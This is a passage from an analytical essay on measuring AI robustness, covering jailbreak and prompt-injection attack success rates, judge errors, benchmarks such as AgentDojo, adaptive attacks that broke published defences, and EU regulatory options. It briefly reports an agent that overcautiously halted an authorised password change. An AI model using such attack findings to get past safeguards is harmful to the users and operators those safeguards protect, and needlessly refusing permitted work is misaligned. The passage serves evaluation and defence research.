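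Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on Llama 2. The newer method varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. The ASR stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings with one response per request, but rose with more random settings when the best of 49 responses was used. Greater randomness reduced the chance of success for many requests, but for others it raised that chance from almost zero to slightly above, which is enough for an attacker with many attempts.

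They also asked Llama 2 each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times, with highly random sampling, and the ASR was 83%. In an earlier evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The five-point difference is unreliable because the judges were not identical, but much of the apparent power of some jailbreaks may come from asking repeatedly. A fair test of a jailbreak needs a baseline that repeats the plain request equally often.

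Those 160 requests come from an evaluation by Chu and colleagues that illustrates a failure of validity. They wrote the requests to represent violations of AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these questions is harmless, but the evaluation counted each answer as a successful attack. Chu and colleagues also reported that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded over 80% of the time on two OpenAI models, despite the company's ban on such use. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless questions.

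Validity also depends on the judge. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected measurement is

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. The measured attack success rates are therefore 46% and 60%. A buyer would conclude that the first model is safer, but the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

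Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often misclassified a safe response style of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that error with other models. They recommend that testers report a judge's error rates separately for each model and each type of attack. Someone who knows those rates, and not just the judge's overall accuracy, can solve the equation for α and correct the measurement.

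False positives inflate the measured ASR most when the true rate is low or there are many attempts per goal. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags each reply with an independent probability of 1%. After 100 attempts per goal, the measured ASR would be about 63%.

### How much the judge can change

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much such choices can change a result. They ran eight types of jailbreak on three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. Three judges assessed the responses.

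The simplest judge was keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The second was a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The third was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, with the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a published method for assessing jailbreaks. StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero. For any other response, the judge rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is

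(specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, a success, while two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5 and fail. The table shows average ASRs over the three models:

| Type of attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
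| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The attack that used less common languages ranked first under keyword matching and last under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted these responses as successes because they contained no refusal, but they gave the attacker no help. Adjusting for a judge's strictness would not have corrected the table, since the classifier was more lenient than the Qwen3 judge on the first attack and stricter on the other two.

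Changing the number of attempts also changed the ranking. On Vicuna, with Qwen3 as the judge, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% and one that uses fictional scenarios scored 32%. The rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fictional-scenario attack had a single response. Nguyen and colleagues then cut the rewriting attack to one search and gave the fictional-scenario attack five responses, so that each had at most five attempts per request. The rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66%. Because both attacks were changed at once, the experiment can't show which change caused the reversal.

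In a last experiment, they sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times in its original wording. The ASR had been 0% under all three judges with one response per request. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. One researcher's informal reading of the responses gave about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

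These models are small and mostly old, and Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 judge or claim that the differences are statistically significant. But the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is too large to be due to chance, and the translated replies show the source of most of it for at least one model. The exact figures for the closer comparisons are less reliable.

### HarmBench and AgentDojo

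Shared benchmarks remove some of this variation by fixing the goals and the judge. HarmBench (2024), a collection of harmful requests with a trained classifier as the judge, is the usual choice for jailbreaks. The classifier is convenient, but it is a neural network and has adversarial examples of its own. An attack program that searches for replies the classifier accepts may find one that doesn't help with the harmful request. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

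AgentDojo, also from 2024, tests how agents handle prompt injection. It places an agent in one of four simulated settings: an office workspace, online banking, travel booking or the messaging service Slack. The user gives the agent a task, and the benchmark plants the attacker's instruction in data that a tool returns, such as an email. Programs written for each task then check the outcome, so AgentDojo doesn't need a language model to interpret replies.

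The benchmark gives three figures. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack, utility under attack is the share it completes despite an injection, and ASR is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met. An agent that did nothing at all would have a perfect ASR of 0%, which is why the other two are necessary. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, used all three to compare defences for Gemma, an open-weight model from Google:

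| Defence | Utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| PromptGuard 2, a filter | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| SecAlign++, a training method | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| RAISED, a training method | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |

The filter more than halved the ASR, but under attack the agent completed fewer of its users' tasks with the filter than with no defence. SecAlign++ and RAISED have almost the same ASR, yet SecAlign++ reduced ordinary utility by seven points and RAISED by one. Dhouib and colleagues describe how an agent with an earlier kind of defensive training stopped halfway through an authorised password change because it had learned to distrust instructions in tool outputs and would not use the verification code a tool had returned.

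### Static and adaptive tests

All the ASRs in that table come from static tests, in which the attacker's text is fixed before the tester runs the defended model. A static test takes few resources to run, is repeatable, and measures how well a defence copes with known attacks. An adaptive attacker tries an attack, looks at the result and revises the attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, includes both static and adaptive tests. Its adaptive tests start with the injection already on a page, revise it after each failure, and reset the simulated environment before every attempt. The benchmark fixes its definition of success for each attack in advance, which prevents a tester from loosening it later.

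Researchers on image classifiers had learned to insist on adaptive attacks after years of broken defences. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers on language models forgot the lesson. They chose twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection and attacked them with methods that they tuned to each one. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero:

| Defence | Approach | ASR under adaptive attack |
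|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks or wording added to the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repetition of the user's task | Above 95% |
| RPO | Optimised wording added to the prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
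| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran the same attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the rates were as low as 1%. A company could hardly have chosen among these defences by their published figures, because nearly all of them looked close to perfect.

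The re-tested rates don't form a ranking either, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure, so the goals, models and attacks differ from row to row. They also had large computing resources and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence score, which is more than many real attackers have. In line with Kerckhoffs' principle, they wanted to find out whether a defence holds against someone who knows how it works.

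People did even better than programs. More than 500 participants in an online competition attacked the defences. Between them, they succeeded in every one of a selected set of cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people because it combines the efforts of hundreds of them, but it still shows that the automated search missed weaknesses in nearly a third of those cases. On image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs found changes that no human would have found.

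He et al. found a smaller gap when they tested seven defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, on AgentDojo in 2026. They compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On a small Qwen3 model, the average ASR rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Three defences that had looked strong in static tests had ASRs of up to 50.0% under adaptive attack. On a Llama model, the average ASR rose by 11.5 percentage points.

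Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases. To save computing time, He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as a "vulnerable subset". Static attacks might also have succeeded more often on those 40. The results therefore support the claim that a system with a low static attack success rate can still have serious weaknesses, but the 20-point gap does not isolate the effect of adaptation.

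*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) gives a better controlled comparison, with 100 HarmBench requests and a Qwen model:

| Attacker | Successes without the defence | Successes with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 33 | 11 |
| Varied attempts, without seeing the replies | 70 | 41 |
| Adaptive | 72 | 48 |

The defence stopped two-thirds of otherwise successful attacks in the static test, but only one-third under adaptive attack. An attacker who never saw the model's replies did nearly as well as one who did, so most of the increase in successful attacks did not depend on feedback. Hiding error messages or a filter's scores would therefore have given a developer little protection in this experiment.

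Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines Progent, a defence that sits outside the model and restricts which tools the agent may use. Progent cut the average ASR on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack reached only 2.6%. Rewording an instruction is less useful against a rule that forbids the action itself. But the experiment covered one attack design and one weak model, and its author warns that an attacker might achieve the goal using only allowed tools.

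### When the attack fails

A low adaptive ASR can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak. Dhouib and colleagues faced this problem with RAISED when they tried PISmith, an automated attack that learns from a reward each time an injection works. For most combinations of model and defence, no injection worked, so the reward stayed at zero and did not distinguish nearly successful attempts from hopeless ones. An image attack fails in much the same way when the gradient is zero everywhere.

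Dhouib and colleagues could have published those runs as an adaptive ASR of 0%, but they left them out of their results and wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They limit their claims for RAISED to static attacks. The low rates in the AgentDojo table therefore do not establish whether the defence would hold against an adaptive attacker or break easily, as MetaSecAlign did.

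An assessor who sees a low adaptive ASR can check whether the same attack, with the same number of attempts, succeeds on the undefended model. If it fails there too, the low ASR reflects a weak attack and isn't evidence that the defences work. The assessor can also try a stronger attack, since a weaker one can understate the ASR. Kurakin and colleagues ran a publicly available adaptive attack on Gemini 3.6 Flash, with all of Google's defences in place, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo cases (2.5%). Their own attack succeeded in 6 of the 80 (7.5%), with no more than 25 attempts per case.

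He and colleagues tested their own defence, RETA, against six adaptive attacks. RETA trains the agent to check each action against the user's task. The ASR stayed below 10% under each attack and averaged 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another. This is stronger evidence than a static test, but developers' own adaptive tests of image defences often proved too optimistic.

### Prompt-injection rates in late 2026

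By autumn 2026, the leading models resisted most of the attacks in public collections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Kurakin and colleagues report that when testers later reused attacks from that competition on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, fewer than 1% worked. But reusing old attacks on a new model is a static test, so Kurakin and colleagues built an adaptive one.

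The benchmark has 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a user's task and a tool returns a planted instruction. The attacker's goal is a harmless but unrelated action, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking. Using harmless goals separates a model's ability to resist planted instructions from its ability to recognise harmful actions, which other benchmarks test together. A model may refuse to transfer money to a stranger because it recognises a fraud, yet still follow a planted instruction that looks innocent. An attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended with almost exactly the intended details, which a program can check without a language model as judge. Teams of AI agents that shared notes carried out the attacks, with up to 320 attempts per scenario.

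When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, the ASR was 13% after 150 attempts and 34% after all 320. When three older Gemini models attacked Argon, the ASR was 0% after 150 attempts. An adaptive ASR can therefore become outdated when better attackers become available, even if the defended model hasn't changed.

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the documents that report a model's test results. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports an ASR of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average rates from an August 2026 update to OpenAI's card for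 GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, and indirect attacks, in which the instructions arrive through a tool, succeeded 3.77% of the time.

| Model | Test | Attempts per goal | ASR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
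| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | Rate per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind, adaptive | 150 | 66% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind, adaptive | 320 | 90% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind, adaptive | 150 | 13% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind, adaptive | 320 | 34% | Kurakin and colleagues |
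| Kimi K3, an open-weight model | Google DeepMind, adaptive | 150 | 95% | Kurakin and colleagues |

The table supports comparisons within a test at the same number of attempts. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8, and Gemini 4 Argon did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table doesn't show that Opus 5 is more robust than Argon, which faced a stronger attacker with at least ten times as many attempts. It also doesn't rank Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, because the tests differ and a per-attempt rate of 3.77% could correspond to anything from about 4% to 44% after 15 attempts, depending on whether the successes are concentrated on a few easy goals or spread evenly.

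Safeguards outside the model can affect ASR as much as the model does. According to the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, as reported by VentureBeat, the model had a per-attempt ASR of 31.5% as a browser agent without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external defences in their main tests, so their rates describe the models, not the products people use. Article 15 holds providers responsible for the whole system, so the rate with safeguards is more relevant to compliance. The rate without them shows how much depends on the safeguards continuing to work.

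The setting in which an agent works also affects its attack success rate. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A single figure for the model would have misled users of at least one of the two products.

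Opus 5 had a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of all the situations such an agent might meet, the result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. That calculation accounts only for sampling error, not for attackers better than the ones in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

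## The argument for adversarial robustness as the measured objective

A regulator that wants evidence of robustness could make adversarial robustness a measured objective, meaning a quantity that providers must test, report and perhaps keep above a set level. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A regulator can enforce a requirement only if someone can check whether a provider has met it.
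2. Adversarial robustness has an exact definition, and testers can repeat the tests.
3. A system that withstands the worst change within a budget also withstands every accidental error within that budget.
4. Developers can improve the number by known methods.

The conclusion is that adversarial robustness should be a measured objective under the robustness requirement. To show that it should be the only one, the argument would also need the premise that other measurements would add little.

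### Who has proposed what

Researchers have often connected attack tests with regulation, but the works closest to this argument each support only part of it. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of OpenAI's GPT models, linked its attack tests to a draft of the AI Act that required technical solutions against adversarial examples, but it also linked its tests of privacy and of performance on unfamiliar data to that draft. *Trustworthy AI*, a tutorial by Singh, Vatsa and Ratha (2021), covered adversarial robustness alongside fairness, explainability and privacy, and left open how to measure trustworthiness automatically.

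*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviews 63 publications on how to evaluate the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Simulated attacks are one of many measures it covers for technical robustness and safety. Another is an index that combines the severity, likelihood and detectability of failures.

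Only one of these proposals describes a regulatory scheme built around adversarial robustness. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) suggested that governments license private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to AI companies. The paper illustrated the idea with attacks on the deep learning models in commercial drones.

### The drone prototype

Clark and Hadfield call this example a prototype, but it is a design on paper. They built no regulator or testing software, attacked no drones and reported no robustness figures. The scheme would work as follows:

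1. A government agency sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve. It could be a national aviation authority or a city.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. The law requires companies that make drones, use them or supply their models to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The private regulator tests the models. It may also advise on adversarial training or run formal verification.
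5. The agency audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

The government would therefore set the target, and the private regulators would choose the methods. Clark and Hadfield do not propose a figure. They give the "frequency of successful attacks during deployment" as an example of a possible metric, and say the agency could also use performance audits, case studies and reviews.

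The frequency of successful attacks in deployment differs from robust accuracy, which a laboratory can estimate before a drone goes on sale. It also depends on how many people attack drones and how many attacks the operators notice. Suppose two fleets use the same model, and half of all attacks on it succeed. If one fleet is attacked twice and the other 200 times, the first will suffer about one successful attack and the second about 100. An agency that compared only these counts would penalise the second operator for being attacked more often.

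Clark and Hadfield concluded that regulatory markets could combine the speed of private companies with public accountability, and they urged governments and industry to explore the idea. They warned that such markets would need careful design and strong government oversight, and would not suit every context. They chose adversarial attacks because they are a known risk that takes advanced expertise to address, and did not argue that resistance to attack is the best overall measure of safety.

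### Checking compliance without a metric

Regulators can enforce a duty only if they can check compliance, but the check doesn't have to produce a number. Clark and Hadfield distinguish performance-based regulation, which specifies results, from management-based regulation, which requires a firm to assess its own risks and plan how to manage them. An inspector can penalise a firm for having no plan, or for ignoring the plan it has, without measuring the product. The AI Act already contains such duties, requiring providers of high-risk systems to have processes for managing risk and quality.

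*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) considers how this approach would work for driver-assistance systems. The EU's questions on robustness are so broad that the developer has to argue that it has taken sufficient measures. Safety engineers already make a similar argument in an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a product is safe enough for its intended use. A robustness score could be part of that evidence, but an assessor could also judge a case without one.

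A firm can follow a plan and still sell a vulnerable product. Clark and Hadfield describe a failure of this kind in aviation. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US regulator had delegated much of its oversight to manufacturers. A 2015 government inquiry had found that the remaining oversight focused on checklists and minor paperwork errors instead of safety-critical systems. Inspectors can check such paperwork without learning much about the aircraft.

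Numerical tests can fail too. Clark and Hadfield also mention the carmakers whose software detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance to pass it. The regulators had a metric and a limit, but the cars still polluted more on the road than in the laboratory.

Premise 1 therefore supports a check of either the process or the result. The better reason for measuring the result is specific to attacks. Expert reviewers accepted many image-classifier defences that other researchers later broke, and an inspector who reads a provider's description of its precautions is unlikely to do better.

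### What an exact definition leaves open

Robust accuracy has an exact formula, unlike "robustness" in general. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed influential papers and found that researchers used "robustness" to mean performance under attack, on new kinds of data, on different subgroups, with missing inputs and on reworded questions. They also found that policymakers did not agree on how to define or measure robustness. A regulator who chose adversarial robustness would at least be asking every provider about the same concept.

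But the formula gives a result only after someone has chosen the threat model. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides this choice into "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, and "robustness to what", the changes the system must withstand, such as those within a given norm and budget. Robust accuracy settles the first by counting every error equally.

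Robust accuracy can be the wrong metric. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects safe videos for children, where letting through a harmful video is much worse than blocking a harmless one. Suppose testers attack two filters on 50 harmful and 50 harmless videos, and each filter makes 20 mistakes. Both have a robust accuracy of 80%. If the first lets through 20 harmful videos and the second blocks 20 harmless ones, parents would have good reason to prefer the second. A regulator could see the difference by measuring precision, the share of the videos let through that are harmless, which is 71% for the first filter and 100% for the second.

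A standards body could answer this objection by fixing the threat model for each type of product. It would state which errors count, which changes the attacker may make and which attacks the tester must run. RobustBench already does this for a few image datasets and produces a usable ranking. Deciding how much the attacker may change would be a decision about risk, because a stricter limit makes every product look safer. Specifying the threat model precisely would not show that it matches real attackers.

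A repeatable test can still overestimate robustness, because a laboratory that runs the same weak attack twice will get the same inflated figure. For attack-based figures, a regulator therefore needs a fixed test to compare products, and also needs new attacks to check whether the comparison is still valid.

### From deliberate attacks to accidental errors

Premise 3 is true by definition, at least for certified inputs, but many accidental changes, such as fog, fall outside the usual perturbation budgets. Tocchetti and colleagues also note that natural changes are more likely than adversarial ones in real use. The practical value of the premise therefore depends on whether resistance to small attacks carries over to larger natural changes.

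*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Robustness to synthetic changes, which researchers make by altering existing pictures, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, such as a newly collected set of photographs. Training on more diverse data was the only intervention that helped with several natural changes, but some models gained no robustness from 100 times as much training data.

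Later research suggests that adversarial training can even make a model worse at handling natural changes. The reason involves spurious features, which correlate with the correct label in the training data but don't determine it. In Waterbirds, an image dataset for testing this problem, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A classifier that relies on the background can score well, but it makes mistakes when a water bird stands in a forest.

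Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use a mathematical model of such data that shows how large the effect can be. In their model, a linear classifier combines evidence from a genuine feature, such as the bird, and a spurious one, such as the background. The two features can differ in how easy they are to recognise. If they are equally easy, with a separability of 1 in the model's units, the formula gives these accuracies:

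| Weight on the background | Birds on the usual background | Birds on an unusual background | Test with 95% usual backgrounds | Test with 50% usual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Half the weight on the bird | 91.0% | 67.3% | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| Same as the weight on the bird | 92.1% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 71.1% |

A developer whose test data resembled the training data, with 95% of birds shown against their usual background, would choose the last classifier, even though it does no better than chance on birds with an unusual background.

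*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) found that adversarial training can make a model rely more on the background of an image. This happened with the l2 norm and with the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. With the l∞ norm, it happened only when the spurious feature was larger in scale than the genuine one. An intuitive explanation is that an attacker limited to small changes can hide a faint marking on a bird but not a whole lake, so the model learns to rely on the lake.

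Moayeri and colleagues also found that spurious features can improve adversarial robustness if they still match the labels in the test data. A provider could therefore report a higher robustness score for a model that relied more on the background, and a regulator could not tell from the score how the model would perform if the backgrounds changed.

Wang and colleagues have since found that the harm depends on the data. They trained one classifier on unaltered data, used it to create adversarial versions of that data, and trained a second classifier on those versions. The l∞ changes made the second classifier rely less on the spurious feature when the data were only moderately biased, or when they were highly biased but the genuine feature was easy to learn. Ordinary adversarial training gave similar results in their experiments. However, the theory covers linear classifiers and the experiments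 used artificial data, so the results show that a benefit is possible, but not how often it occurs in products.

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also found a benefit on real data. It took models trained on recordings aimed at particular birds and tested them on recordings from microphones left running outdoors. Adversarial training helped the models handle this natural change. The result may not hold for X-rays or road signs, but it shows that adversarial training doesn't always make natural robustness worse.

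Developers could also keep the worst-case test but change what it covers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the norm with a model of natural variation, which describes how a particular nuisance changes inputs. Developers can learn this model from data and train the classifier against the changes it produces. For the hospital with a new X-ray machine, they could in principle learn how images differ between machines and look for the most harmful difference. Premise 3 would then cover many more accidents, but only those the learned model represents correctly.

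A regulator who measured only adversarial robustness would therefore not know whether natural robustness had improved or declined.

### The cost of a better score

Adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy, so a developer who gets a poor result knows what to try next. This makes robust accuracy more useful than a metric that nobody can influence. The objection to premise 4 is about what else changes with the score.

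Clean accuracy often falls when models are made robust, as in Bunzel's comparison of robust and ordinary models. Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in current methods or unavoidable. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) calculated the gap in clean accuracy between the best possible ordinary classifier and the best possible robust one. In their mathematical model, the largest gap grows with the square of the l∞ budget, so halving a small budget cuts the gap to about a quarter. At small budgets, robust classifiers should therefore be able to reach near-perfect accuracy, but practical methods rarely achieve it.

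More data may also reduce the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) cites earlier research in which additional unlabelled data did this. The evidence as a whole suggests that better methods can reduce the tradeoff, but a provider has to use the methods available when the law applies.

Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on clean inputs depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary traffic-sign classifier misreads 1% of clean signs and every altered sign, while a robust one misreads 8% of clean signs and 30% of altered ones. If attackers alter 100 signs out of a million, the ordinary classifier makes about 10,100 mistakes and the robust one about 80,000. The robust classifier makes fewer mistakes only if attackers alter more than one sign in eleven.

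This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which favours the ordinary sign reader. An attacker can choose the junction where a missed stop sign will do the most damage and use the same trick on every car that passes. Even so, a rule that rewarded robust accuracy and ignored clean accuracy could make roads more dangerous. Clark and Hadfield recognised this problem in their drone example, where adversarial training can make drones worse at their work. They hoped that private regulators would compete to find techniques that reduced performance less.

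The effect on equal performance across groups is less clear. Wang and colleagues list a loss of fairness among the drawbacks that earlier researchers had reported, and Owotogbe and colleagues include fairness in a longer list with privacy, explainability and usability. The Waterbirds calculation shows how fairness could suffer. Patients from a group that is rare in the training data may be like birds on an unusual background, in that the cues that work for most patients lead to wrong predictions for them. The gap between groups grows if adversarial training makes the model rely more on those cues, as Moayeri and colleagues found in some cases, but it shrinks under the conditions that Wang and colleagues identified.

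An overall score can hide either result. Suppose a test has 90 pictures of people from a large group and 10 from a small one. Before adversarial training, the model correctly classifies 63 pictures from the large group and five from the small group under attack, so robust accuracy is 68%. After training, the numbers are 72 and two. Overall robust accuracy rises to 74%, but the small group's falls from 50% to 20%. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a separate figure for each group, as the AI Act already does for accuracy in a provider's technical documentation.

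### Specification overfitting

The robustness score in that example improved while the system became worse for some of its users. Roth and colleagues call this specification overfitting. A requirement is a broad aim, such as robustness, and a specification is a particular test or metric that stands in for it. Specification overfitting occurs when a developer improves the specified metric at the expense of the main task, other metrics or the wider requirement.

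A developer might train a sign reader against l∞ changes because the official test uses them, and not notice that the system has become worse at reading signs in fog. This can happen without any dishonesty, but deliberate gaming is also possible. McCormack and Bendechache cite researchers who recommend public benchmarks for attack tests but warn that developers may game them.

To find out whether researchers guard against the problem, Roth and colleagues searched major AI conferences and journals for papers published between 2018 and mid-2023 that proposed, measured or improved such metrics. They found 1,172 papers, of which 442 looked relevant from their abstracts. They took the most cited of these for each year and field, and kept 74 after a closer reading. Robustness was the most common subject, with 44 papers.

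Sixty-two of the 74 papers tried to improve a metric. Sixteen of those 62 reported neither a second such metric nor a detailed analysis of the main task, so a reader could not tell whether the improvement had made something else worse. Six didn't report ordinary task performance. Only two of the 74 papers combined several metrics with a detailed analysis of the main task. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use the metric, and one gave concrete advice, about fairness in healthcare.

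The survey measured how often researchers checked for specification overfitting, not how often it happened. It covered highly cited research papers, and companies preparing a product for sale may behave differently. But a standards body that adopted a metric from this literature would usually find little guidance on what the metric leaves out.

Roth and colleagues argue that the AI Act makes the problem more serious because it assumes, without saying so, that every requirement has at least one metric that measures it accurately, and that changing a system to pass a test won't harm its overall performance. Their criticism of the second assumption goes somewhat too far, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy as well as robustness and cybersecurity. A provider that ruined its system's accuracy to pass an attack test could still be in breach. The criticism is stronger for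 properties that have no test of their own, since a harmonised standard would give providers a reason to concentrate on whatever it measured.

One remedy is to keep part of the test secret. Roth and colleagues suggest withholding some metrics from developers while they improve a system. Clark and Hadfield proposed something similar for drones, with private regulators keeping sets of attack types that their clients never saw in advance. A model that had learned to resist only the published attacks would then do badly. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a test, which weakens the advantage in premise 2. Hidden attacks also would not reveal a loss of accuracy in fog, so the regulator has to measure that separately.

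### One metric, several metrics or a repository

A single headline metric would be the easiest to understand. Buyers could compare products, and providers couldn't choose whichever measure made their system look best. It could work for a narrow class of products with the same task, similar inputs and the same likely attackers. But high-risk systems under the AI Act range from credit scoring to medical devices, and no single threat model fits them all. A single metric would also give providers the strongest incentive to improve one number and neglect everything else.

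A set of metrics reduces that incentive because damage in one area is more likely to show up in another metric. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) applies this approach to Article 15. Its checks include stress tests, monitoring for changes in the incoming data, deliberately caused faults and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. Some cover whether the provider has carried out a procedure, so the checks as a whole combine measurement with the process duties that premise 1 leaves out.

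Owotogbe and colleagues go further and treat test results as one kind of evidence in an audit, along with logs, monitoring data and documents. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers. The survey shows wide support for broad audits, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the list work well in practice.

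When a set of metrics gives conflicting results, it is hard to decide what to do. If a system scores 95% in fog and 45% under attack, an average of 70% hides the weakness. A separate minimum for each metric would reveal it, but someone must then choose several minimums instead of one. Testing also becomes more expensive, and a provider may spend money on attack tests for a system that no attacker can reach.

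Tamponi and colleagues try to solve this last problem by matching the tests to the product. They argue that the relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For instance, a self-driving car needs protection against attacks, but an epidemiologist's model for forecasting the spread of a virus may not. They propose general standards with common terms and principles, and more detailed standards for each field that list the changes a system is likely to encounter.

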